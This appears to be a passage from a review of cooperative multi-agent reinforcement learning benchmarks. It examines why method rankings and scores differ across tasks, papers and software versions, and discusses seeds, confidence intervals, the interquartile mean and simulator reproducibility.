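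In Spread, where each agent should cover a different landmark, QPLEX was the best of the 11 methods with four agents and the worst with eight, while MAPPO rose from fourth to first. But QPLEX's score with eight agents was −13,260 ± 6,200 (a 75% interval). A 95% interval for five seeds would be about twice as wide and would include MAPPO's −5,926. The number of landmarks also grows with the team, so Spread does not isolate the effect of team size.

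*Coordination Matters* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose because its task, STAT, lets researchers change the map size, the number of jobs or the number of agents while keeping the other two fixed. The study also found that policies with similar outcomes can coordinate in different ways. Two methods that score the same on one task might therefore score differently on another where one of those ways no longer works.

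Some methods work better when agents choose from a short list of actions, and others when actions are continuous. MADDPG needs a mathematical workaround to choose from a list, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its poor results in grid worlds to this. It scored 0.5 in the tiny four-robot warehouse, where MAPPO scored 49.4. In MetaDrive, where steering and braking are continuous, Lee and colleagues found that MADDPG scored 414 at the junction, much closer to MAPPO's 455.

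But MADDPG also came fairly close in Spread, with −141.7 compared with −133.5. The actions there must have been discrete too, because QMIX ran on the same task and can only handle discrete actions. RWARE's rare rewards probably account for some of MADDPG's failure. The type of action also can't explain why MAT and CommFormer swap places between driving and hands, since both tasks have continuous actions. The number of action values might matter, since each car has two and each hand has 26, but nobody has tested this separately.

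Action type limits which methods researchers can rank on the same benchmark. QMIX cannot control a MetaDrive car unless someone replaces the continuous steering and braking with a discrete set of options, which changes the task.

A method may rank low only because its settings don't suit the task. Son and colleagues tested MAPPO with an exploration bonus on a task where agents enter a corridor from both ends. A weight of 0.1 on the bonus worked well, while 0.02 and 1 both made results worse. A comparison that used only one of these weights could have ranked MAPPO near the top or near the bottom, depending on the weight. Son and colleagues' own method also needs some tuning, although they say it avoids this burden entirely. One of its settings worked best at about 0.1 on a balancing task and 0.7 in the corridor.

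Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning, citing preliminary tests that showed no significant differences. However, their Overcooked results make the default settings hard to trust. In Asymmetric Advantages, MAA2C scored 487.8 and MAPPO 0.3, even though the two methods are closely related. Unsuitable settings for MAPPO are a plausible cause. Poor settings may also explain CommFormer's 12.4% at the MetaDrive junction, because MAT, the method it builds on, reached 84.2%.

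Changing the reward can change the ranking even within one simulator. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) tested methods on mixed-motive tasks and varied only how much each agent's reward depended on the others'. Methods with centralised training led when rewards were purely private. Under the benchmark's standard mix of an agent's own and others' rewards, independent learners led in some environments, and a fully cooperative reward changed the order again. MetaDrive is also a mixed-motive task and is used with several reward rules, so its rankings may be just as sensitive.

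### A ranking that stayed the same

Changing the task does not always change the ranking of methods. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) generated tasks with different "cooperation profiles" and trained five algorithms on them with 30 seeds. Some profiles were clearly harder, but the algorithms finished in the same order on every profile. An algorithm's advantage over the average shifted by at most 0.019 in exit rate, the study's measure of success.

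One explanation is that 30 seeds remove the chance reversals that four or five seeds produce. Another is that the profiles all belong to one family of tasks, and that larger changes, such as going from a grid to a pair of robot hands, reorder the methods. Both may be true. The agents also learned little, since a million training steps raised the average exit rate by only 0.03 to 0.06, and the order might change with longer training. Running the four older methods from Lee and colleagues' study with 30 seeds per task would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but would require 1,200 training runs for the ten tasks.

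## Why scores on the same task differ between papers

In the Robotarium's Material Transport task, a good team leaves little material in the zones. MAPPO earned a higher average reward in the version that Lee and colleagues used than in the one that Jain and colleagues used (2.7 compared with 1.3), but it also left more material (18.3 units compared with 15.7). Torbati and colleagues, who created the task, reported a reward of 4.5 with 8.4 units left.

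### One task name, three transport problems

| | Torbati and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO's reward | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Units left | 8.4 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Robots | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum steps per episode | 71 | 70 | 60 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 5 million | 0.5 or 0.2 million |
| Policies behind the score | Best of five | All five | All four |
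| What a robot learns about its teammates | A message, one of four symbols | Their positions | Nothing directly |

The reward rule explains how a team can earn more while leaving more behind. In the original settings, Torbati and colleagues give the team 0.025 for each unit loaded and 0.075 for each unit delivered, and subtract 0.1 at every step. A unit carried all the way therefore earns 0.1, exactly the cost of one step. If the zones start with $M$ units and the team leaves $L$ of them after $H$ steps, then

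$$r \approx 0.1\,(M - L - H),$$

ignoring penalties and any loads still on the robots at the end. The reward depends on the starting amount and the length of the episode as much as on what the team leaves behind.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar rule without its coefficients. Jain and colleagues list coefficients ten times as large in an appendix, but their reported rewards fit the original values. With the original values, the formula gives a total of about 99 units in the zones for Jain and colleagues' version and 105 for Lee and colleagues'. The results for four other methods in the four-simulator study give between 99 and 115 units, so the assumption is plausible.

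If this is right, the ten extra steps in Jain and colleagues' episodes account for 1.0 of the 1.4-point difference in reward. The original version seems to have started with about 120 units, and this extra material would explain more than half of its lead over Jain and colleagues' version.

The 2.6-unit difference in leftover material is too small to show that either team did worse, because the standard error of Lee and colleagues' average alone is about 4 units. Jain and colleagues' own results for MAPPO differ by far more, with an average of 15.7 units left over five policies but 37.2 in the simulated runs that accompany their hardware test.

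The training budgets differ even more than the scores. Dividing training steps by episode length gives about 350,000 episodes for Torbati and colleagues, 71,000 for Jain and colleagues, and 8,300 or 3,300 for Lee and colleagues. Yet Lee and colleagues' robots left about as much material as Jain and colleagues' robots, which had trained for at least eight times as many episodes. The budget was not the only difference between these two studies, because Lee and colleagues had modified MAPPO and their robots could observe their own loads.

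Torbati and colleagues' figure is also higher than a mean would be, because it comes from the best of five seeds. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers had chosen MAPPO's settings on a simpler navigation task, using two seeds.

### The junction with 8, 10 or 30 cars

The signal-free intersection in MetaDrive has a similar history. Even the original paper by Li and colleagues gives the multi-agent scenes 20 to 40 cars in its list of tasks and more than 50 in a comparison with other simulators. Both figures could be correct, since new cars keep arriving.

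| Study | Cars at the start | New cars replace finished ones | Actions | How the study scores success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (CoPO) | 30 | Yes | Continuous | Arrivals as a share of all cars that appeared |
| Hazra and colleagues | 10 | No | Discrete | Episode ends when any car's run ends |
| Zhang and colleagues (COIN) | 30 | Yes | Continuous | Share of cars that crossed |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 | Not stated | Continuous | Percentage, without a definition |

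Lee and colleagues report 97.7% success for MAPPO, while Peng and colleagues report 60.5% for IPPO. The number of cars could explain the whole difference, so these scores don't show that MAPPO drives better. With 48 cars, MAPPO succeeded only 33.5% of the time in Lee and colleagues' own test. The studies also mix individual and shared rewards in different ways.

A score can depend as much on how a paper defines success as on how well the cars drive. If each car independently has a 97.7% chance of arriving, the chance that every car arrives is 83% with eight cars and 50% with 30. The same policies could therefore score 98% in a 30-car test if a paper counts the cars that arrive, or 50% if it counts only the episodes in which every car arrives.

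When cars are replaced during an episode, the success rate also depends on whether cars still driving at the end are counted. Suppose 120 cars appear during an episode, of which 85 arrive, 5 crash and 30 are still driving when time runs out. Taken literally, Peng and colleagues' definition gives 85/120, or 71%. A study that counts only cars that arrived or crashed would report 85/90, or 94%.

Lee and colleagues report a higher success rate (97.7%) than safety rate (94.8%) for MAPPO. So under their definitions, either a car can succeed in a run counted as unsafe, or the two percentages have different denominators.

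Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the most similar set-ups, but CoPO's lead over IPPO was 18.5 points in the earlier paper and 5.2 in the later one. A new method's margin over an old one can therefore depend heavily on who ran the old one. Differences in tuning or in the simulator's version could explain the gap between these two papers.

### When one paper gives two answers

Matching another paper's settings can be difficult because they may be unclear. Lee and colleagues give two training budgets for the Robotarium tasks, one 2.5 times the other. Someone who repeats the experiment with the larger budget and gets a better score cannot tell whether the improvement came from better code or longer training.

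The caption also conflicts with the description of the experiments. It calls the study's spreads two standard deviations, while the description says that tables show standard deviations.

The robot-hand success rates are also somewhat uncertain. They come in 10-point steps, which would make sense if Lee and colleagues tested each trained policy ten times. For a policy that succeeds half the time, a score based on ten attempts has a standard deviation of about 16 points. Averaging over four seeds reduces this to about 8 points, before counting any differences between the policies themselves. CommFormer's lead over MAGIC on the bottle task is slightly smaller than that, at 7.5 points.

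### Two counts of how researchers report results

These problems are common in the field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined how 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 tested their methods. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they evaluated agents during training, or how many evaluation episodes they used. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, a test that removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter.

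Gorsane and colleagues also collected published scores for QMIX, the most popular method in their data, on the StarCraft maps. The scores varied widely on several maps. On MMM2, differences in the game's version and the length of training explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on both of these and on every other detail they reported. The remaining differences must come from details that the papers left out, or from chance.

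The choice of maps can change a conclusion even when the data stay the same. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the raw results published with the StarCraft benchmark, which covered four methods on 14 maps with five runs each, and confirmed the original finding that QMIX was the best method. They then kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, as many papers do. On those six, QMIX no longer did better than VDN, and VDN learned faster.

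There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps out of 14. A researcher who chooses after seeing the results can easily find a set that favors their method, and even a set chosen beforehand can still be unrepresentative by chance. Gorsane and colleagues therefore want the designers of each environment to name a fixed set of tasks that every paper must use.

They also propose default settings for experiments:

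- ten training runs per method, each with a different seed
- 2 million training steps for methods that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, and 20 million for those that cannot, such as MAPPO
- 32 evaluation episodes after every 10,000 training steps
- a final test of 320 episodes, using the policies from the best point in training
- published code, settings and raw results

The final test uses the best point in training but keeps all ten runs, whereas Torbati and colleagues tested only the best single run. Gorsane and colleagues accept that the right number of training steps depends on the task, but their default for MAPPO is 40 to 100 times the number Lee and colleagues used on the Robotarium tasks.

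In a follow-up, *How much can change in a year?* (2023), Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers, except on easy maps. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth of the new papers did not describe how results were combined into one score.

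With so few papers, the drop from 75% to 63% could be chance, since the standard error of the second figure is about 9 points. Singh and colleagues also give 33.8% and 31% for the reporting of spread in the old and new papers, but it is unclear whether these are the shares that reported it or the shares that didn't. They are probably the shares that didn't, which would match the third that Gorsane and colleagues found. The follow-up also reports that 16.1% of the new papers used MAPPO and 25.8% used MADDPG, but these percentages match five and eight papers out of 31, not any whole number out of 29.

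### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap interval

For results that cover several tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean with a bootstrap confidence interval. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose a method has these success rates in four training runs on each of two tasks:

- Task A: 90, 80, 70, 10
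- Task B: 60, 55, 50, 5

In order, the eight scores are 5, 10, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Leaving out the two lowest and the two highest gives

$$\frac{50 + 55 + 60 + 70}{4} = 58.75.$$

The ordinary mean is 52.5, because the two failed runs pull it down. If the 10 had been a 40, the mean would have risen by almost 4 points and the interquartile mean would not have changed. The median, 57.5, is also little affected by extreme scores, but it uses only the middle two scores and so varies more than the interquartile mean from one set of runs to another.

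The bootstrap estimates how much the result might change with new seeds. A computer draws four scores at random from task A's four, allowing repeats, and does the same for task B. It might draw 90, 70, 70 and 10 for A, and 60, 60, 50 and 5 for B, which gives an interquartile mean of 60. Another draw might include each task's lowest score twice, with 80, 70, 10 and 10 for A, and 55, 50, 5 and 5 for B, which gives 31.25. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing from each task separately makes this a stratified bootstrap and keeps every task equally represented.

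This procedure cannot make up for having too few runs. The four scores on Task A alone have an interquartile mean of 75. They can be resampled in 256 equally likely ways. In 13 of these, the 10 appears at least three times, which gives an interquartile mean of 10. In another 13, the 90 appears at least three times, which gives 90. Each group makes up 5.1% of the draws, and a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so the interval runs from 10 to 90, the entire range of the data. Lee and colleagues also used four seeds.

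The interquartile mean can also leave out failures that matter. In the example, the method failed badly in two of eight runs, and neither affects the result. Someone deploying a single trained team would want to know about that 25%. Gorsane and colleagues also ask for performance profiles, which show the share of runs that reach each score and would reveal the failures.

Before pooling tasks, the protocol rescales returns with the same formula that Papoudakis and colleagues use, so adding a method can change how the other methods rank. The bootstrap resamples only the runs, so it doesn't account for this effect or for the choice of tasks.

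### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers follow the protocol unevenly. Tessera and colleagues used ten seeds and tested whether their differences were significant, and *Certifying cooperation* used 30 seeds. But Zhang and colleagues used eight, Jain and colleagues, Papadopoulos and colleagues and *Coordination Matters* each used five, and Lee and colleagues used four. Research with fewer than ten runs therefore still appears, although these seven papers are examples rather than a survey and cannot show how common each practice is.

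Faster simulators let researchers do more runs in the same time, as Singh and colleagues hoped, but researchers don't always do more. Jain and colleagues made training 20 times faster than in Torbati and colleagues' software but still trained five policies per method, the same number as before.

Papers also report uncertainty differently. The table shows what four of these papers would print after the ± for five runs with a standard deviation of 10 points.

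| Measure | Used by | Printed value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Lee and colleagues, apparently | ± 10.0 |
| Standard error | Jain and colleagues | ± 4.5 |
| 75% confidence interval | Papadopoulos and colleagues | ± 6.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | *Coordination Matters* | ± 12.4 |

A reader who compares the printed values directly could conclude that one method is almost three times as consistent as another even when the runs are identical.

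### What return leaves out

Even a carefully measured return can be a poor indicator of what a team did. On the junction task in the four-simulator study, CommFormer earned only 12% less reward than MAPPO, although it rarely succeeded and MAPPO nearly always did.

Success rates leave things out too, because two teams can finish the same work with very different amounts of wasted effort. *Coordination Matters* measures this waste in STAT, a simulated task in which agents choose jobs on a map, travel to them and carry them out. When several agents choose the same job, the closest one gets it and the others lose that step. The study counts three things each time agents choose:

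- Conflicts are the jobs that more than one agent chose.
- Forced idling is the number of agents that lost their step.
- Assignment diversity is the number of different jobs that agents end up with.

The table applies these measures to five agents choosing among jobs A to E.

| Choices | Conflicts | Forced idling | Assignment diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A, A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
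| A, A, A, A, B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The number of conflicts shows how many jobs agents competed for, and forced idling shows how much time they lost to that competition. Throughput is the number of jobs completed per step.

The researchers trained up to nine methods in each of nine versions of STAT, with five seeds each, and compared every pair of methods within each version. In 121 of the 276 pairs, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts, and nine differed at least fivefold in one or both.

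These figures support the claim that teams with similar returns can behave differently, but the twofold threshold makes some differences look larger than they are. Forced idling and assignment diversity always add up to the number of agents making a choice. If one team of five averages 0.1 idle agents per choice and another averages 0.2, their forced idling differs twofold, but their diversity, at 4.9 and 4.8, differs by 2%. The study found that diversity varied less between teams with similar returns. It also compared averages without checking whether each twofold gap was larger than chance would produce with five seeds.

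STAT's return also separates the methods poorly. In 244 of the 276 pairs, the returns were within 3% of each other. On a task with a larger penalty for wasted steps, return might reflect more of the waste.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence, because it changed only the reward. The researchers retrained three methods with an added penalty for every agent that lost its step, then scored them without the penalty. Conflicts fell by 22.4% for FDQN, a version of deep Q-learning that splits up the team's decision, by 11.7% for QMIX and by 3.8% for independent Q-learning. The return changed by less than 0.4% for all three, so a comparison of returns alone would have missed the penalty's effect.

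The approach also works on older benchmarks, with different measures for each. In Level-Based Foraging with two agents, MAPPO and independent Q-learning had almost the same return (0.984 and 0.994), but the agents trained with independent Q-learning made 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up items and collected them 16% faster.

Low interference is not always a good sign, because robots that do little work rarely block each other. In a small warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO got in each other's way far less often than those trained with IPPO (0.16% of movements cancelled, compared with 2.27%), but they also made far fewer deliveries (0.12 per episode, compared with 2.7). Interference should therefore be reported together with a measure of completed work.

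In all three environments, agents move around a space, so the results may not carry over to negotiation or to tasks that depend heavily on messages. To use the measures, researchers also have to judge what counts as poor coordination in each new task. In Material Transport, they could count how often slow robots drive to the far zone, but only after deciding that such trips are a mistake.

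## Software versions and reproducibility

Two papers can report different scores for the same task, reward, training budget and seeds because their experiments ran on different software. Each experiment depends on several layers of software and hardware. The simulator defines the task, and its physics engine calculates how things move. An interface passes observations and rewards to the learning code, which updates the policies. The graphics processor (GPU) and its drivers carry out the calculations. The table separates changes to these layers that have a reported effect from those that only give reason to suspect one.

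| Layer | Change | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | An update to MetaDrive | Reported: parking-lot success fell by about 40 points |
| Game engine | StarCraft II 4.6.2 to 4.10 | Reported: developers warn that scores are not always comparable |
| Physics engine | New default forces in Isaac Gym | Suspected |
| Collision filter | Different solvers in JaxRobotarium and the laboratory | Reported for the robots' commands, suspected for scores |
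| Interface | How software records the end of an episode | Suspected |
| Learning code | Details of the implementation | Reported |
| Deep-learning library | Three PyTorch versions in one study | Suspected |
| GPU | Repeating a run with the same seed | Reported by users |

### MetaDrive before and after an update

In the clearest case, MetaDrive's own developers, Li and colleagues, note that their results on version 0.2.5 differ from those Peng and colleagues had published, and attribute the difference to simulator updates. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, first in the earlier paper and then on version 0.2.5. Curriculum learning starts with a quarter of the cars and adds the rest in stages.

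| Method | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 70.8 → 64.6 | 60.5 → 73.9 | 82.9 → 74.7 | 72.4 → 74.2 | 61.1 → 20.9 |
| Centralised critic | 64.3 → 69.0 | 67.7 → 71.6 | 81.1 → 48.6 | 67.4 → 65.3 | 54.0 → 14.4 |
| Curriculum learning | 65.5 → 81.5 | 62.0 → 67.9 | 73.7 → 53.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 | 60.6 → 16.2 |
| CoPO | 73.7 → 73.7 | 79.0 → 77.8 | 86.1 → 79.7 | 79.7 → 73.4 | 65.0 → 21.0 |

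In the parking lot, all four methods lost between 39 and 45 points. IPPO's drop is about 18 standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The similar drops across methods suggest that the task became harder or that the scoring changed. IPPO's 8-point drop at the tollgate is much less certain, because the standard deviation across its runs rose from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

The update also weakened the original evidence for CoPO. Its largest lead over IPPO, at the intersection, shrank from 18.5 points to 3.9, about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lead in 2026, so the simulator change could plausibly explain why CoPO's advantage looked so much smaller in their paper.

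Li and colleagues do not say which update mattered, and the simulator may not have been the only difference. They give the neighbourhood radius as 40 metres in their list of settings and 10 metres in their text. A change in radius cannot explain IPPO's drop in the parking lot, because IPPO does not use the neighbours' data. Curriculum learning may also have trained for longer in the later experiments, which would help explain its 16-point gain at the roundabout.

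A more direct test is to run the same trained policy on two software versions. In *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, published under the name decisionforce, Peng and colleagues warn that performance in the old scripts for displaying trained agents "varies largely" because of changes in MetaDrive. They give no figures, but training cannot be the cause if the policies were already fixed.

The installation commands on the same page fetch MetaDrive 0.2.5, but a note below them says to install the latest version, which is now a much later release. Someone could easily run the wrong version as a result.

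Scores can differ even with the right version number. A mirrored copy of metadriverse's *MetaDrive Multi-agent Environment Benchmark Results* also gives results for version 0.2.5. IPPO's success rates on four of the six tasks are within 4 percentage points of the paper's, but the other two are far lower, at 4.4% for the tollgate (74.7% in the paper) and 24.0% for the bottleneck (74.2% in the paper).

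The scores on that page are each seed's highest success rate during training. Policies usually act partly at random during training, and a car that randomly leaves a tollbooth too early fails. That could explain some of the gap if the paper's scores come from separate tests with less randomness. The code may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

### StarCraft II and its JAX rewrite

SMAC runs on a commercial game, StarCraft II, so its results depend on the game's version. The original SMAC results came from version 4.6.2, while many later experiments used 4.10. SMAC's developers warn in their installation instructions that performance is not always comparable between versions. Version differences explain some, but not all, of the variation that Gorsane and colleagues found in QMIX's scores on the map MMM2.

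SMAX avoids this dependence because it simulates similar battles in JAX instead of running StarCraft II. It simplifies the combat and leaves out some units, including the medivac, which heals others. The MMM2 map includes a medivac, so SMAX has no equivalent.

The enemy units also behave differently. In the original SMAC, they head for a fixed location and attack whatever they meet on the way, while in SMAX they search for the agents' units using their own local information. A policy that wins by luring enemies away in SMAC might therefore fail in SMAX. A 90% win rate in one is not equivalent to 90% in the other, even on maps with the same name.

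### The end of support for Isaac Gym

The robot-hand tasks in Bi-DexHands and the quadruped tasks in MQE run on Isaac Gym, which NVIDIA labels legacy software on its *Isaac Gym* page. Developers can still download it, but NVIDIA no longer supports it and recommends Isaac Lab instead.

Old software can stop running on new hardware. In the forum thread *Isaac Gym Preview 4 incompatible with RTX 5080 (Blackwell SM_120)*, a reply traces the problem to the physics engine's compiled GPU code. This code supports only older generations of NVIDIA processors and lacks the intermediate code that a newer driver could translate for the RTX 5080. Users cannot recompile the engine themselves because its source code is closed.

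Another user, in *Isaac Gym + 4090 issues*, was trying to reproduce a published robotics result on an RTX 4090. The run stopped with an error from a different software layer, the compiler that PyTorch calls at runtime. A newer PyTorch might fix that error, but it could not add the missing physics code for the RTX 5080.

The physics also changed while Isaac Gym was still under development. Its last release, Preview 4, fixed faults in elastic collisions and friction settings, and turned on gyroscopic forces by default. These forces affect how a spinning object tumbles. If $\omega$ is its angular velocity, $I$ its resistance to rotation about each axis and $\tau$ the turning force on it, then

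$$I\dot{\omega} = \tau - \omega \times (I\omega).$$

Without the last term, the gyroscopic one, an object in free flight keeps spinning at the same rate about the same axis. The term can make the spin unstable. For example, if a flat object has moments of inertia in the ratio 1:2:3 and spins at 5 radians per second about the axis with the middle moment, a small wobble more than doubles in half a second.

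This could matter in Bi-DexHands' throwing task, where the reward depends partly on an object's orientation. A policy trained without the forces might reach for the wrong side of the object. This expectation is based on the equation rather than on measured scores.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, Isaac Lab replaces three older frameworks, including IsaacGymEnvs, the collection of learning tasks for Isaac Gym. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes plans to add another physics engine, Newton, and NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* covers changes that can break code written for version 2.

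Moving a Bi-DexHands task to Isaac Lab would let it run on current GPUs, but it would also create a new version of the benchmark. Researchers would need to rerun the older methods on that version before comparing a new method with them.

### JaxRobotarium's fast simulator and its collision filter

Jain and colleagues rewrote the Robotarium's simulator for speed and checked whether the robots still moved in the same way. In 30 runs for each of two controllers, four simulated robots drove to random waypoints for 10,000 steps. The old and new trajectories differed by 0.00 to two decimal places. The new simulator took 9 to 11 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the original. Jain and colleagues report a speed-up of 140 to 150 times, though their average times give 150 to 155. These runs used a CPU, so the speed-up did not depend on a GPU.

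The match covers the robots' motion and the two controllers, but not the collision filter. The laboratory's computers do not support JAX, so their filter uses a different solver to find the safe velocities closest to the requested ones. Jain and colleagues observed that the two solvers can return different solutions to the same problem.

That is surprising for the version of the problem given earlier, because it has only one exact solution. Suppose two sets of velocities, $u$ and $v$, were both safe and equally close to the request $\hat{u}$. Their midpoint would also be safe, because the filter's conditions are linear in the velocities. It would also be closer to the request:

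$$\left\lVert \tfrac{u+v}{2}-\hat{u}\right\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-\hat{u}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v-\hat{u}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert u-v\rVert^2.$$

So $u$ and $v$ could not both be the best answer. They probably differ because numerical solvers stop once an answer is close enough, and these two stop at different points.

Jain and colleagues found that slight changes in the robots' positions in Predator-Prey sometimes made the prey react differently, which changed the whole chase. The solver mismatch might therefore have contributed to the large gaps between simulated and real scores, along with wheel slip and delays.

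Researchers could test this in simulation by running one trained policy with each solver from the same starting positions and comparing the number of tags. If the tag counts matched, the solver would be an unlikely cause of the gap.

### How an interface can change what agents learn

An episode can end because the task is over (termination) or because time has run out (truncation). A car that crashes will receive no more reward, but a car still driving when time runs out could have received more, so the learning code should add an estimate of that future reward.

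Suppose a car is still on the road when the episode reaches its time limit, and the value function estimates its remaining return at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the training target for the last step should include 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Code that treats the time limit as a real ending omits this term, which trains the value function to predict almost no remaining return on an ordinary stretch of road.

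Early versions of the Gym interface used a single flag for the end of an episode, while later versions use separate flags for termination and running out of time. According to Farama Foundation's *v0.25.2 Release Notes*, the old format cannot represent an episode that does both at the same step, so Gym's conversion records only the termination. This is right for learning because no future reward remains. Learning code that never checks why an episode ended is a bigger problem. The CoPO code requires Gym 0.19.0, which predates the two flags.

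Updates can also change the tasks themselves. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) list several such changes to MPE2, the current version of the multi-particle environments. Version 1.0.0, from April, made episodes end after a successful capture, and version 1.1.1, from September, corrected the rewards in a treasure-collecting task. If agents lose 0.5 points per step and an episode ends ten steps sooner, their return rises by 5 points even if they act as before.

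Giving each changed task a new version number prevents such scores from getting mixed up. The developers of HighwayEnv, another driving simulator, did this in July 2026 after finding a fault in how cars detect their neighbours. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) for that simulator list new versions of the affected tasks. A paper that gives the full task name then shows whether its results come from the corrected version.

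### Learning code and implementation details

Two implementations of the same algorithm can differ in how they scale rewards, initialise networks or limit updates. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that such details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an earlier algorithm, in single-agent tasks. Similarly, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that once QMIX had comparable code-level improvements, it outperformed several newer methods that had been reported to beat it in StarCraft team tasks.

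These findings affect how to interpret the four-simulator study. Lee and colleagues describe two techniques that stabilise training, value normalisation and active masking, but do not list either among the things they matched between methods. If some of the older methods lacked these techniques, that could explain part of the new method's lead. This is less likely to explain its lead over MAPPO, whose original code already normalises values.

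The MetaDrive benchmark's code saved the five policies with the highest success rates during training. For curriculum learning, these came from the early stages, when there were few cars on the road, and they did badly in full traffic. metadriverse therefore left curriculum learning out of its separate test results. Including those policies would have made the method look worse than it was.

The deep-learning library may also cause differences. Lee and colleagues used PyTorch 2.1.0 for MetaDrive, 2.0.1 for the Robotarium, and 2.4.1 for the quadrupeds and robot hands. They do not explain why, but simulators often require particular versions of other software. They used Python 3.8 and CUDA 11.8, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, throughout. Their system specification lists the processors but not the simulator versions, which the MetaDrive results suggest matter more.

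The different PyTorch versions should not bias comparisons within a task if every method ran on the same version. Between simulators, the version changes along with the task, so the study cannot separate their effects. Nothing in the results suggests that PyTorch caused the changes in ranking, and the tasks differ far more than the library versions do.

### The same seed can give different results

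Even with a fixed seed, a GPU can produce slightly different results from run to run, because it adds many numbers in parallel and rounding makes the sum depend on the order of addition. For example, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

The differences are usually tiny, but reinforcement learning can amplify them. A change in the last digit of a network's output may lead to a different action, which changes the next observation and all later training data.

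PyTorch's developers warn that its different implementations of attention add numbers in different orders and may not give identical results. MAT and CommFormer rely heavily on attention, so they could be affected. PyTorch has a setting that enforces repeatable calculations, but in the setting's warning-only mode, PyTorch prints a warning and still uses the non-repeatable implementations.

Users have also reported that whole training runs differ when repeated. In *Reproducibility Concerns with GPU*, a team used the learning library Ray to train an agent twice for 10,000 steps with the same seed and settings, and got different reward curves. In *"Rewards" in repetitive tests are clearly different*, an Isaac Gym user had the same problem with the seed fixed at 42 and PyTorch's repeatable mode switched on.

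That user was using PyTorch 1.8.2. In a separate thread, *"rewords" are different under the same conditions*, a maintainer of the Isaac Gym tasks wrote that the repeatable mode seemed broken in versions after 1.8.1. The two reports are consistent, but neither establishes the cause.

Physics engines can also cause results to differ. According to NVIDIA's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, Isaac Lab gives identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and simulator version, but results can vary on other hardware. For cloth and soft objects, it does not guarantee identical results even on the same machine.

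Parallel copies of a task can also behave differently within one run. Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab place the copies at different points in one large space, and numerical precision falls with distance from the centre, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*. With 32-bit numbers, positions are stored in steps of 0.12 micrometres about one metre from the centre and 7.6 micrometres at 100 metres. In *Individual envs are not deterministic?*, two copies placed at the same point behaved identically, but with 36 copies the results did not always match. Repeating the whole set from the same seed should still give the same overall result.

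The word "seed" can mean different things. In an example from the CoPO code, eight runs differ in the seed for the driving environment. The learning library separately generates random numbers to set the networks' starting values and choose actions. A researcher needs all of these seeds to repeat a run.

Rounding differences mostly act like an additional random seed. They make a single run impossible to repeat exactly, but averages over many runs should stay about the same. A simulator update, however, can change the average itself, and running more seeds on one version will not reveal the change.

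### Shared libraries, containers and released logs

Several projects try to reduce these differences, each at a different layer.

| Remedy | What it standardises | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| EPyMARL | Learning code for the methods that Papoudakis and colleagues compared | Simulator and game versions |
| MARLlib | Many tasks and methods through Ray | Results may depend on the Ray version |
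| BenchMARL | Training settings and reporting, on a PyTorch library | Simulator versions |
| JaxMARL | Tasks and learning code, both in JAX | Tasks may differ from the originals, as SMAX does |
| PettingZoo | The interface, with version numbers for tasks | Learning code |
| Containers | Most of the installed software | GPU and driver |
| Released logs and models | The data behind a published score | Whether new training gives the same score |

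A shared library is most useful for comparing methods within one study, because the methods then share much of their code. It does not make two studies comparable if they use different releases. A poor choice in the library can also spread to every paper that relies on it. For example, the unequal learning rates that Jain and colleagues used for MAPPO and IPPO came from JaxMARL.

A container packages a program with the other software it needs. This packaging would help with running the CoPO code, which requires Python 3.7, MetaDrive 0.2.5 and old versions of several smaller packages. A container would not make Isaac Gym run on an RTX 5080, because Isaac Gym's physics code would still lack support for that GPU.

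Logs and trained models remain useful even when the software no longer runs. metadriverse released training curves, test results and the best policy for each method and task, so others can recalculate its scores. It did not release the raw training results or the policies from earlier in training, because the files were too large. Anyone who wanted to choose policies by a different rule would have to retrain them.

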